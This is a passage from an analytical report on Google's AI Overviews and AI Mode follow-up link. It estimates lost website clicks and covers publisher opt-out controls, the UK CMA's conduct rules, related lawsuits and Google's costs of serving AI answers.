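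0.65 × 0.38 + 0.35 × 0.63 ≈ 0.47 clicks

The loss is then about 0.11 clicks per replaced search, or one visit for every nine follow-ups. This probably understates the loss, because the experiment's figure for AI Mode covers whole conversations. If AI Mode produces only 0.07 clicks, the lower estimate, the loss is 0.40 and Adams was too relaxed about it.

Lily Ray, founder of the search consultancy Algorythmic, expected Google's new features to reduce traffic "across the board" but saw an opportunity for shops and local businesses. Ray thought a larger share of their visitors would buy something, because Google would send people better matched to what they offer. A shop that loses 20% of its visitors makes as many sales as before if the share who buy rises by a quarter. A news site that earns money from ads on each page has no such gain to offset its lost visitors, which may be why publishers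 and retailers react so differently to the same forecast.

### Replaced or additional searches?

Google's argument depends on people asking more questions. Three days after the phone test began in December 2025, Robby Stein told a Reuters conference that clicks to websites were "largely stable" and that "the pie is growing very, very fast", as Dastin and Hu reported. In June 2026, Google wrote that people were asking "entirely new kinds of questions".

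The effect of a follow-up on websites can be written as:

change in clicks = a − r × s

Here *a* is the number of clicks a follow-up produces in AI Mode, *s* is the number an ordinary search would have produced, and *r* is the share of follow-ups that replace such a search. With *s* at 0.47, the change per 100 follow-ups is:

| Follow-ups that replace a search | If AI Mode gives 36 clicks per 100 | If AI Mode gives 7 clicks per 100 |
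|---|---|---|
| All | −11 | −40 |
| Half | +13 | −16 |
| One in ten | +31 | +2 |

Websites break even when *r* equals *a* ÷ *s*, which is 77% in the middle column and 15% in the last. So websites can gain even if some follow-ups aren't new, but nearly all would have to be new if AI Mode produces as few clicks as in the last column.

In the earlier sleep example, the question about heart rate during deep sleep seems to replace a search, because people often type such questions into Google. "Yes please" is not a search the person would have typed, although the answer might save them one they were about to make. Many follow-ups fall between these two, and the person asking might not know what they would have done otherwise.

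Google's best-known claim on this subject is that AI Overviews increase queries by over 10% for the kinds of searches that show them. PPC Land traces the figure to Alphabet's July 2025 earnings call, before the link to AI Mode was introduced. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment. At that rate, Google's figure would mean roughly four extra searches per person over two weeks, too small an effect for the experiment to confirm or rule out.

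Even if the 10% increase in searches is right, 38% fewer clicks per search would still reduce total clicks by about a third (1.10 × 0.62 = 0.68). Later growth in queries is weak evidence that people are asking new questions, because it includes replies such as "yes please".

The experiment may contain better evidence. The extension recorded everything people typed in AI Mode, and Agarwal and Sen counted 12,507 conversations among the 295 people in that group, or about 42 each. People in the other two groups made about 91 searches each. Perhaps people in the AI Mode group combined several searches into one conversation, which would support the publishers. But many of them also left the experiment early, which could explain the difference too, and the totals don't show which explanation is right. It would help to compare how many separate questions people asked per day while they were still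 taking part.

Google could run a cleaner test by showing the "Ask anything" box to a random half of users and counting the ordinary searches each half makes over the following days. If the half with the box made 80 fewer ordinary searches than the other half for every 100 follow-ups, *r* would be 80%.

### Entering AI Mode without choosing it

Another objection is that people tap "Show more" to finish reading, but the tap covers the search results and opens a chat box. Schwartz complained about this in January, and Search Engine Roundtable showed a post by Michael Jarrett, who had seen the design the day before launch and seemed confused by it. When some overviews began to expand without a tap, the search specialist Chris Long wrote that Google was pushing AI Mode "as the default search experience". DesignRush, a marketing site, noted that the old button had at least made people decide whether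 to read on or scroll down to the links.

Google replies that AI Mode is optional. A spokesperson told Brooker that it "is not the default experience in Search" and that people can choose to follow up there. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* also says that people have to click to enter AI Mode but can't switch off AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google's reply is a fair answer to Long, since someone has to type a question before AI Mode responds, but it doesn't answer Schwartz, because a person on a phone can't read the whole overview without covering the results.

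Some people expect the choice to disappear. Tom Critchlow, an executive at the advertising company Raptive, predicted in November 2025 that Google would do something like merge the two products early in 2026, according to PPC Land. Ray called it "a big deal" that AI Mode had not become the default by May, but expected it to become the default once Google could earn as much from ads there as in ordinary search. Robert Hart wrote in The Verge on the day of the January launch that Google was making Search "less about links and more about AI" (*Google Search now lets you ask AI Overviews follow-up questions*). He asked Google when it planned to do away with Search entirely and got no immediate reply, though he also thought the switch to AI Mode looked very easy to use. The Verge's parent company is suing Google over its advertising business.

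Google also says that people preferred the new design in its unpublished tests. The experiment provides a little public evidence against the idea that people generally prefer conversational search. On a five-point scale, people using the ordinary results page rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at 4.0 or 4.1. The AI Mode group's ratings were between 2.9 and 3.2, even though the people who disliked it most had probably left. However, this group got AI Mode for every search, and people might like an optional follow-up much more.

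Schwartz said sarcastically of Google's tests that searchers like the design, "so who cares about the impact to content creators". People could like the design even if websites lose visitors, so Google's claim about preference doesn't rebut the complaint about clicks.

### Unpredictable links for small sites

Khromova argued in February that the switch to Gemini 3 had hurt small websites most. A small site may depend on links in one or two AI answers and can lose them without changing its pages, while a large site appears in so many answers that its gains and losses roughly cancel out. Ordinary turnover in links and the fault at Google could explain much of the effect Khromova described. The follow-up link adds to the uncertainty because AI Mode picks new sources for each answer.

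But more answers also give a site more chances of being linked. If a small site has a 20% chance of a link in any answer on its subject, and the chances are independent, then an overview and two follow-up answers give it a 49% chance of at least one link (1 − 0.8³). The objection is therefore stronger when it is about planning than when it is about total visibility. A site owner who ranks third for a search can reasonably expect to rank near there next week, but can't expect the same of a link in an AI conversation.

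Google promises "prominent links" throughout. *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that by June Google had added more links within the text and previews of websites. But *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (Southern, 2026) found that the links in overviews lead to several destinations, some of which aren't websites. Counting links is therefore a poor test of Google's promise. The News Media Association's request was more specific than that promise. It asked for prominent credit designed to get people to visit the source.

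### Traffic that site owners could not see

When Google launched the link, site owners had no separate figures for AI Mode, so they could not tell whether it was increasing or reducing their traffic. Buttle had asked for such figures in 2025. In Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, said there was "not enough data" to decide whether to stay in Google's AI answers. An unnamed respondent to the British consultation complained in *Publisher Conduct Requirements* that Google provides detailed, almost immediate data for paid search, much less for unpaid results, and the least for AI features.

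Google partly met this objection when it began reporting clicks from AI features around 1 December 2026. It also said that half of the sites appearing daily in these features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, looked at a small, unrepresentative group of sites and did not see this on most of them. AI impressions had risen on all of the sites, but click-through rates had fallen on most.

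Google's claim also implies that about half of sites do no better in AI answers, and the reports still leave out the clicks that sites lose.

### What specialists told their clients

On launch day, Search Engine Journal advised site owners to watch for changes in which pages Google cites. There was good evidence that the cited pages change, but a single check is almost useless. If a site appears in half of all answers to a question, one check has a 50% chance of missing it, and an estimate from 20 independent checks still has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Adelle Kehoe of Similarweb, which sells this kind of data, called it "very directional" in Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search*.

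Something Inc., a marketing agency, advised clients to check whether they still had a link after three follow-up questions. This was one of the few pieces of advice about the hand-off to AI Mode. It makes sense in principle, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly. With five plausible follow-ups at each step, there are 125 conversations after three questions, and nobody outside Google knows which ones people have.

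EMARKETER suggested that becoming a trusted source for AI answers could matter more to brands than visits. In Seer Interactive's figures for the third quarter of 2025, which PPC Land reported, brands with a link in an overview had higher click-through rates on both ordinary results (0.70%, compared with 0.52% for brands without one) and ads (7.89%, compared with 4.14%). A link is unlikely to nearly double the clicks on an ad, so a better explanation than the link itself is that Google tends to cite well-known brands that people were already inclined to click on.

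EMARKETER also recommended focusing on purchases and bookings, and on exclusive material that a summary can't replace. Adams similarly advised publishers to stop producing the kind of content that overviews already replace, at least if the aim is traffic. The Reddit study supports this advice for overviews, but much less for AI Mode. Wilson-Beales found that, on two sites, recent articles got a higher click-through rate in AI answers than older ones. The same was true in the sites' ordinary search results, so this isn't evidence that news has a special advantage in AI answers.

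In July, speakers at a Press Gazette event urged publishers to experiment with opting out. Tobitt (2026) reported in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out* that it would be a "travesty" if none did. This was better advice than most, because a site that tries it gets evidence about its own traffic. Shepard's test later showed that one site could run such an experiment in four weeks, and that it might lose a lot by opting out. Since December, publishers have been able to add up their AI clicks before they start. Wilson-Beales warns that this total measures the traffic at risk rather than the expected loss, because some of those readers would still arrive through ordinary results.

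Wilson-Beales and EMARKETER both wanted publishers and brands to rely less on Google and more on people who come to them directly. This is sensible advice however the follow-up link affects clicks. Other chatbots are not yet much of an alternative to Google. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in the year to December 2025, but chatbots accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views.

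## What site owners can see, refuse and challenge

Site owners can now see how many clicks Google's AI answers bring them, and can keep their pages out of those answers without leaving ordinary search. The click counts and the opt-out each cover AI Overviews and AI Mode together, so owners can't count the visits that began with a follow-up question. Publishers have won more from the British competition regulator than from the American courts, where a judge has dismissed the best-known claims over AI Overviews.

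### Search Console since 2025

On 17 June 2025, Google confirmed that Search Console counted clicks, impressions and positions from AI Mode. It added them to the totals for ordinary web search, according to PPC Land's *Google finally gives Search Console its own generative AI visibility reports*. Site owners therefore couldn't tell whether a rise in clicks came from ordinary links, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Search Console also counted each AI Mode follow-up, such as "yes please", as a new query, without labelling it.

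Google first reported the AI figures separately on 3 June 2026, four months after it launched the follow-up link. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) described a report on AI Overviews and AI Mode with breakdowns by page, country, device and date, down to the hour. Google started with a small group of sites and gave the report to all websites on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). The report contained only impressions, so site owners could see how often Google displayed their links but not whether anyone clicked them.

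If an answer links to two pages of the same site, Google counts one impression on the report's chart and one for each page in the table below it, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. Overviews contained about a third more links after the switch to Gemini 3, but a site that gained a second link in an answer would see no change on the chart.

Clicks and click-through rates followed on 1 December 2026. In *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Google also announced "query groups", which sort searches into topics. Google says it can't show individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many are unique.

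In the same announcement, Google said that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Pichai said in 2025 that Google as a whole sent billions of clicks a day. The AI features' share of those clicks is hard to estimate because "billions" is so imprecise. If the figures were two billion a week and two billion a day, for example, the share would be about 14%, but many other pairs of numbers are possible.

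### Visits that began with a follow-up

The report doesn't identify these visits. Suppose Google cites a review site in 1,000 overviews about smart rings. Eighty of the searchers ask a follow-up question, and AI Mode links to the site again in 40 of its replies:

| | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| AI Mode, after a follow-up | 40 | 2 | 5.0% |
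| What the owner sees | 1,040 | 12 | 1.2% |

The owner sees only the bottom row, and many other combinations would produce the same figures. The 40 conversations in which the site lost its link don't appear, although the owner would most want to know about those.

Many publishers asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, consulted on new rules for Google. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), reports Google's response that people can move between the two while keeping the context of their query, so dividing the clicks between them would misrepresent what people do. Google also said that separate figures would be highly volatile, for a reason the CMA redacted as confidential.

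So Google gave the hand-off it had built as a reason for not reporting the two products separately.

This isn't very persuasive. Google presumably knows which answer contained the link someone clicked, and whether the person had already typed a follow-up. It could give separate figures for overviews, AI Mode opened directly and AI Mode reached from an overview. Volatility is a weak objection from a company that offers hourly data, and owners could still look at the combined total if the separate figures fluctuated. Google has a better case with the longer answer behind "Show more" on phones, which could reasonably count as either product.

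The CMA nevertheless accepted combined figures, because it thought they gave publishers enough information to decide whether to stay in.

The report has other gaps besides the lost clicks it can't count. Wilson-Beales points out that Google's help pages don't explain whether clicks on a Top Stories box (a row of news headlines) inside an overview count as AI clicks. If they do, some news sites' healthy click-through rates may come more from those headlines than from citations. The interface that other software uses to collect Search Console data also leaves out the AI figures, so owners have to export them by hand.

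### A tag on British clicks

When someone in the UK clicks a link in an AI Overview or AI Mode, Google adds "googsrc=ai-uk" to the page's address. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Added googsrc=ai-uk To UK Google Search AI Features*, attributes this to the CMA's ruling.

With the tag, a publisher can use its own analytics to check whether visitors from AI answers read more pages, subscribe or leave at once. The CMA preferred this to a quality measure calculated by Google because publishers would trust their own figures more. The tag should also let British sites partly test Google's claim that overviews mainly remove clicks from people who would have left quickly anyway. The test is only partial because a site can compare visitors from AI answers with its other visitors, but has no data on people who never visited.

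*Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links* (Southern, 2026) reports that if a reader copies the tagged address and sends it to friends, their visits carry the tag too. To account for this, site owners can also check the referrer, which is the site that the browser gives as the visitor's previous stop. A visit with the tag but without Google as the referrer may well have come from a shared link.

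Google uses the same tag for both products, so it doesn't show hand-offs between them either. It also covers only part of an international publisher's audience. The Guardian, for example, gets 38% of its revenue from outside the UK, according to figures in the CMA's decision.

### How a site can refuse

For the first two years of AI Overviews, site owners could opt out only by giving up something in ordinary search. The most drastic way was to block Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google, but a site that did so would eventually lose most of its presence in the search results.

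Snippet limits are milder. They let a site shorten or remove the extract under its link in the search results, or exclude particular passages from it. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that they also apply to AI Overviews. But the ordinary link loses its extract too, which gives people less reason to click on it.

Some large websites already block Google-Extended, which keeps their pages out of the training of Gemini models and out of the Gemini app's answers, but doesn't affect AI Overviews or AI Mode. During the CMA's consultation, Google confirmed that it could also leave the pages of sites that block Google-Extended out of fine-tuning, a later stage of training, for models used only to write AI answers in Search. It said it could not remove material that was already in a model.

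The 2026 opt-out is the first control made for these products. Google described itself as "exploring" it around the time of the January launch and "developing" it by 18 March, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026). Google began testing it in the UK in June. Some site owners in the United States and elsewhere had it by early July, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). Google made it available to all websites worldwide on 31 August.

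Owners can include or exclude their site using the control in Search Console's settings. Google includes every site by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Excluding a site removes its content and links from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's news feed for phones. Google says this generally takes one or two days, although some content can take longer.

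A section of a website without its own setting follows the closest section above it that has one. A newspaper could exclude its whole site but include its shopping guides, or do the reverse. It can't yet use the opt-out for a single article.

| Control | What it restricts | What happens to ordinary links | Smallest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Google's collection of pages for Search | Most eventually disappear | A page |
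| Snippet limits | Extracts, including text for AI Overviews | They stay, with less text or none | Part of a page |
| Google-Extended | Gemini training and answers outside Search | No change | A page |
| 2026 opt-out | AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI in Discover | They stay | A directory |

Google still collects an excluded site's pages and uses them for ordinary search. It says in its documentation that the opt-out "isn't used as a ranking or inclusion signal affecting other parts of Search" (quoted in Digital Matters' *Google's Generative AI Performance Report Shows Impressions, Not Clicks*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily verify this because rankings change for many reasons, but the CMA has made keeping to it a legal obligation for searches in the UK.

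### What opting out costs

A site that opts out loses its clicks from AI answers, an estimated 21% of Google clicks in the one published test. It may also lose some news traffic. NewzDash, which tracks news results, found that Google put the Top Stories box inside the overview in 15.5% of the results that had such a box, and in 17.46% of those in the UK. It did not publish its sample sizes. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* reports that NewzDash's Shehata expects the opt-out to remove publishers from these boxes, but Google hasn't confirmed this.

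Each site may do better by staying in AI Overviews, even if all of them would do better by leaving. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 230 for every 1,000 searches that showed one. If so many sites opted out that Google stopped showing the overview, those sites would share the 230 clicks. A site that opts out alone would regain almost none of them, because Google can write the overview from other pages.

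Some sites are harder to replace than others. An overview about sleep trackers can draw on hundreds of reviews, but only one newspaper may have a particular investigation. That newspaper could benefit from being able to withdraw a single directory, because it could hold back its exclusive reporting and leave the rest of its site in AI Overviews.

Opting out doesn't protect a site when people move from an AI Overview to AI Mode. The site's link stays in the ordinary results, but on a phone, tapping "Show more" covers those results, and AI Mode then leaves the site out of every reply. The disadvantage of opting out should therefore grow as more people continue into AI Mode.

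Several publishers asked the CMA for a separate switch for each product. Some feared this bundling of AI Overviews with AI Mode because a publisher might feel it has to be in AI Overviews, which sit at the top of the page, and then have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA agreed that separate switches could work but thought they might make the choice too complicated. Two switches don't seem very complicated compared with snippet rules and inherited settings, and they would have let a publisher keep its link in the overview while keeping its content out of the conversation that follows.

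### The British rules

On 10 October 2025, the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. Under a 2024 law, this status lets the CMA impose rules on how Google behaves. The rules must be proportionate, but the CMA doesn't first have to prove that Google broke competition law.

The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) proposed the rules on publishers' content. It is dated 28 January, one day after Google brought Gemini 3 to AI Overviews and launched the follow-up link to AI Mode. The timing looks like a coincidence, since the CMA had published a roadmap for such measures in June 2025.

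The CMA argues that publishers need Google Search and so have to let Google collect their pages. It says Google then used those pages for AI answers without giving publishers enough choice, information or proper credit. One legal ground for the rules is that Google should not require or encourage publishers to supply content to its AI services as part of appearing in ordinary search.

Google's main defence was that Search is a single integrated product. It also argued that:

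- controls for individual pages would mean collecting pages again and again, at a cost to Google and to publishers
- sites that refused training but stayed in the answers would be "free-riding" on the models
- strict rules on credit could force it to show dozens of irrelevant sources
- publishing detailed information on its systems would help rivals that face no such rules

The final decision came on 3 June 2026. According to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must now give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in AI, explain how it uses that content, and supply clear figures on how people engage with it. It must also take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and give users a clear way to reach them.

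After the consultation, the CMA added a requirement that the controls cover training as well as the use of pages in answers. Google may not lower a site's ordinary ranking for using the controls, or retaliate in other countries. The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for answers that Google shows to people in the UK, so they did not require Google to offer the opt-out worldwide.

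Most of the requirement took effect six months after the decision, on 3 December 2026. This probably explains why Google released its click figures and the British tag two days earlier. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide controls for individual pages. It had told the CMA that these were feasible but needed nine months of work.

The CMA also decided several points in Google's favour. It dropped a plan to make Google publish figures on how factual its answers are, partly because no other company would have faced the same requirement. It rejected a special complaints process for wrongly credited material. Google may still obtain a site's content from open-source datasets after the site has opted out. Many respondents called this a loophole, but the CMA replied that anyone can use those datasets.

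The CMA's decision not to require separate crawlers was probably the biggest disappointment for publishers. Google would have used one program to collect pages for ordinary search and another for AI. A site could then have blocked the AI crawler itself and seen in its own server records what Google was taking, instead of trusting a switch inside Google's system. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA judged it about as effective as better controls but more expensive, because Googlebot accounted for roughly half of all web crawling in May 2025 and Google would have had to duplicate much of that work.

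The rules don't require Google to pay anyone. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the CMA said in January that it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content. If the 12 months run from the day the rules took effect, they end in December 2027. DMG Media, which had reported the 89% fall in click-through rates, was among those who wanted faster action. By June the CMA was willing to bring this work forward "if needed", and it referred to the changes Google had announced on 19 May, the day the follow-up link reached desktops.

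A second set of rules, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It obliges Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. This might become relevant to YouTube, whose share of citations rose after the switch to Gemini 3. But YouTube may have had more of the material that the new model searched for, so the rise doesn't show that Google favours its own site.

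### Brussels and the American courts

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google had abused a dominant position by using publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI. Its theory is close to the CMA's. The Commission suspects that Google uses the pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers properly, and that they can't refuse without losing their place in Search. Google replied that the complaint risked stifling innovation in a very competitive market.

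Unlike the CMA, the Commission has to prove an infringement, but it can then impose a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. It has no legal deadline. In its June decision, the CMA still listed the case among the foreign developments it was following. The worldwide opt-out has since strengthened Google's answer to the complaint about refusal, but it does not address payment or the two years before August 2026.

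In the United States, Chegg, a homework-help company, sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, sued in September. Both argued that Google used its search monopoly to make websites supply material for AI answers if they wanted to appear in the results, and that those answers then took their visitors. Google called the claims meritless and argued that AI Overviews make Search more useful and send people to a wider range of websites.

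Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both companies' antitrust claims and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That article, an AI-drafted and human-edited summary of a column in The Verge, described the challenges in late October as stalled. That seems an understatement, since the claims were dismissed, although plaintiffs can usually appeal.

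Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so these plaintiffs had a better starting point than most. They still had to show that AI Overviews harmed competition in a way antitrust law forbids, and losing visitors to a better product doesn't count. The CMA could act on a similar complaint because it only had to show that its rules were a proportionate response to Google's position. The opt-out will probably make a new American case harder, since a website can now refuse to supply content for AI answers and stay in the search results.

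### Who gets paid

Google is trying out payments in two separate programmes, and only one of them clearly concerns the answers discussed here.

The larger one is a licensing pilot called News AI. Google says about 400 publishers take part, and Abu-Fadel names The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times among them. The other, reported by The Information and Digiday, is a test of payments for content that Google uses in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Verge's column gave no terms for this test, so it is unclear whether Google pays a fixed fee, an amount per citation or something else.

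Google's deals with the 400 publishers are therefore poor evidence that it has begun paying for AI Overviews, though they do suggest that it is willing to pay for news in some AI products. The CMA expects the opt-out to give publishers more bargaining power in such deals, and it plans to watch for new ones as a sign that its rules are working. It couldn't infer much about small websites from a deal with a large newspaper, because Google can replace small websites more easily.

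The method of payment would matter as much as the amount. If Google paid for each citation, much of the money would go to sites other than the ones losing the most visitors. In the experiment, the first ordinary result lost about half its clicks when an overview appeared above it, but most cited pages rank outside the top ten. A review site could rank first, lose half its readers for that search and get nothing, while Google paid fifteen other sites cited in the overview.

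## What the changes cost Google and what they earn

At the prices Google charges software developers, an overview written by Gemini 3 Flash would cost a little under half a cent, about 50% more than one from the previous Flash model. Google doesn't disclose its own costs, but says they have fallen since the upgrade. Revenue is probably the bigger worry, because Google told investors in October 2026 that searches in AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones, and the follow-up link leads more people to AI Mode.

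### What makes an answer expensive

Developers pay separately for the tokens they send to a model and the tokens it produces. For an overview, the input is mostly text from web pages, so the length of the question hardly affects the cost. Pichai said on Alphabet's February call that queries in AI Mode were three times as long as traditional searches, and Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that he gave the same figure in October. Going from four words to twelve adds only about ten tokens to an input that probably runs to thousands. Longer questions cost more mainly if they need more searches or a stronger model.

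Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens for both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Output also includes text that the searcher never sees, because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists one price for "response and reasoning", so a two-sentence overview can be expensive if the model reasons at length first.

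Query fan-out requires Google to run extra searches and the model to process the results. Finout's *gemini pricing in 2026* lists $45 per 1,000 prompts, or 4.5 cents a prompt, for connecting a model to web search under one of Google's business plans. That is ten times the cost of the model in the example below. Google already runs its search index for everyone else, so a few more searches must cost it far less than 4.5 cents.

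Google can save money by reusing work. If thousands of people ask the same question in a day, Google could write one overview and show it to all of them. It hasn't said how often it does this, and SISTRIX found that the wording of most overviews changed from week to week, so Google probably doesn't keep any copies for long. A model can also reuse its processing of text it has already received. AI Cost Lab's *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* puts the price of this "cached" input at $0.05 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate.

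### A worked example

When Google sends some queries to a frontier model, the average cost depends on the share *p* that goes there:

average cost = (1 − p) × cost of the fast model + p × cost of the frontier model

Suppose an overview needs 6,000 tokens of input, made up of instructions and extracts from about fifteen pages, and 500 tokens of output, of which 200 are the visible answer and 300 are hidden reasoning. Google doesn't publish the real counts, so these are guesses. With Gemini 3 Flash, the overview would cost:

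(6,000 × $0.50 + 500 × $3.00) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0045

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.305 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 0.45 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | 1.8 cents |

(The Flash prices come from CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing* and the Pro price from StormRouter's *Google*. Google Cloud charges the same for Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

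On these assumptions, the newer Flash model costs 48% more than the old one. With other token counts, the increase would be between 20%, the rise in the output price, and 67%, the rise in the input price. If Gemini 3 also takes in a third more text, as it may given the growth in cited sources, the input becomes 8,000 tokens and the overview costs 0.55 cents, 80% more than before.

Nobody outside Google knows *p*, but it makes a large difference:

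| Overviews sent to Pro | Cost per 1,000 overviews | Pro's part of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.50 | 0% |
| 1% | $4.64 | 4% |
| 10% | $5.85 | 31% |
| 30% | $8.55 | 63% |

If Pro wrote one overview in five, it would account for half the total cost. The real difference in cost is probably larger, since Google sends Pro the hardest questions and those need more reasoning. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 300, a Pro overview costs 3.84 cents, and if Pro writes 10% of overviews, the average cost rises to $7.89 per thousand. Pro's higher cost may be why Google gave it to subscribers first. When Google opened Pro to everyone in the United States in AI Mode, it kept higher usage limits for people who paid.

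### What a longer conversation adds

A follow-up question in AI Mode triggers new searches and a new answer, so it costs roughly as much as another overview. It costs more if the answer is longer, as answers in AI Mode often are. With 1,500 tokens of output, the cost with Gemini 3 Flash rises from 0.45 to 0.75 cents.

The model may also have to process the earlier part of the conversation again. If AI Mode kept everything, including the extracts from web pages, the third answer would have 18,400 tokens of input and cost 1.07 cents, more than twice as much as the first. That would fall to 0.51 cents if the old text were charged at the cached price. If AI Mode carries over only the earlier questions and answers, which seems more likely, the old text adds about 0.02 cents.

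So the number of questions affects Google's costs much more than the length of the context does. A conversation with three answers costs about as much as three overviews, so Google spends little extra if the two follow-ups replace searches that would have shown overviews anyway.

### Developer prices and Google's real costs

List prices are not Google's internal costs. They include whatever profit Google makes on developers, and they are for the standard model, whereas Google has used custom versions in Search.

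The price developers pay for a model and Google's own cost of answering with it can move in opposite directions. On 19 May, Google switched AI Mode from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which costs developers $1.50 per million input tokens, three times the price of Gemini 3 Flash. In July, Pichai reported that Google had cut the cost of AI Mode responses during the second quarter to its lowest level since launch, although the new model had been the default for the last six weeks of that quarter. Google Cloud has since offered Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75 until the end of 2026, so the developer price can rise or fall from one Flash model to the next.

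List prices still help in estimating Google's costs because Google doesn't have enough chips to meet demand. Pichai said in April that its cloud business would have earned more with enough chips. A chip that is writing overviews can't serve a paying customer, so the cost to Google includes the lost sale, which is presumably closer to the list price than to the price of the electricity.

Google could afford the overviews even at list prices. Similarweb estimates that 43% of searches in the United States show one. If that rate applies to all five trillion Google searches a year and each overview costs 0.45 cents, the total is $9.7 billion a year, compared with about $250 billion in search revenue.

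### What Alphabet says about falling costs

Alphabet has made three statements about the cost of AI answers on its 2026 earnings calls, each about a different set of products:

| Call | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February | Cost per unit of serving fell 78% during 2025 | All of Gemini |
| April | Cost of "core AI responses" down more than 30% since the upgrade to Gemini 3 | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
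| July | Lowest cost per response since launch | AI Mode |

The 78% figure is the least relevant here, despite being the most impressive. It includes Google's chatbot and its sales to developers, and it covers the year before Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews.

The April figure, from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), covers the right products, but it is measured from the upgrade, so it leaves out any cost increase the upgrade caused. In the example above, a 30% cut lowers the cost of a Gemini 3 Flash overview from 0.45 cents to 0.315 cents, almost exactly what the older Flash model cost. If Google's internal costs rose in line with its list prices, it may have spent the first three months bringing them back to their earlier level, which would still be a good result for a better model.

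Pichai credited hardware and engineering for the reduction without saying how much came from each. The week before, Google had announced a new chip for running models, TPU 8i, with 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. At that rate, the same work would cost 44% less (1 − 1 ÷ 1.8). The chip is probably too new to explain much of the April figure, but it could explain later savings.

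Google can also cut costs by using smaller models. At CostBench's prices, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would produce the example overview for 0.08 cents, about a quarter of the cost with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the newer Flash-Lite that Google added to Search in July now writes most ordinary overviews, using it might save more than any improvement to the chips.

### Capital spending

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $91.4 billion in all of 2025. That was more than its operations brought in, so free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell to minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The company's quarterly filing also shows $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

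These sums cover more than AI Overviews, because the same data centres train Google's models and serve its cloud customers. Alphabet doesn't give Search's share. Xinhua reports that cloud revenue rose 103% in the third quarter while Search revenue rose 12%, so the cloud business is probably responsible for much more of the growth in spending than Search is.

The profits of Google Services, the division that contains Search, are a little more informative. Its operating margin was 45.3% in the first quarter of 2026, when AI Overviews switched to Gemini 3, up from the roughly 42.4% that Alphabet's growth rates imply for a year earlier. Ashkenazi said Alphabet charges its divisions for technical infrastructure based on how much they use, so the cost of AI answers should show up in that margin. There was no sign that AI answers were reducing the division's profits, although it also includes YouTube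 and subscriptions, which could hide a decline in Search.

### Ads in the two products

Besides the ads around AI Overviews and below AI Mode's answers, Google has tested formats in AI Mode designed for shopping:

- *Direct Offers* let a retailer show a special offer to someone who seems ready to buy. Gap, L'Oréal and Chewy had joined the pilot by April.
- Another format lists shops that sell the products AI Mode has recommended. The shops pay for their place, but Google describes the recommendations themselves as unpaid.

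In the last week of October, Google brought AI Mode ads to ten more countries, according to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*.

Google doesn't publish the share of AI answers that carry ads. The closest figure, for Search as a whole, came up on the April call, when the JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth said Google had historically shown ads on 20% of queries. Schindler didn't dispute this and saw room for more, because Gemini helps Google match ads to long, complex questions on which it used to struggle to sell ads.

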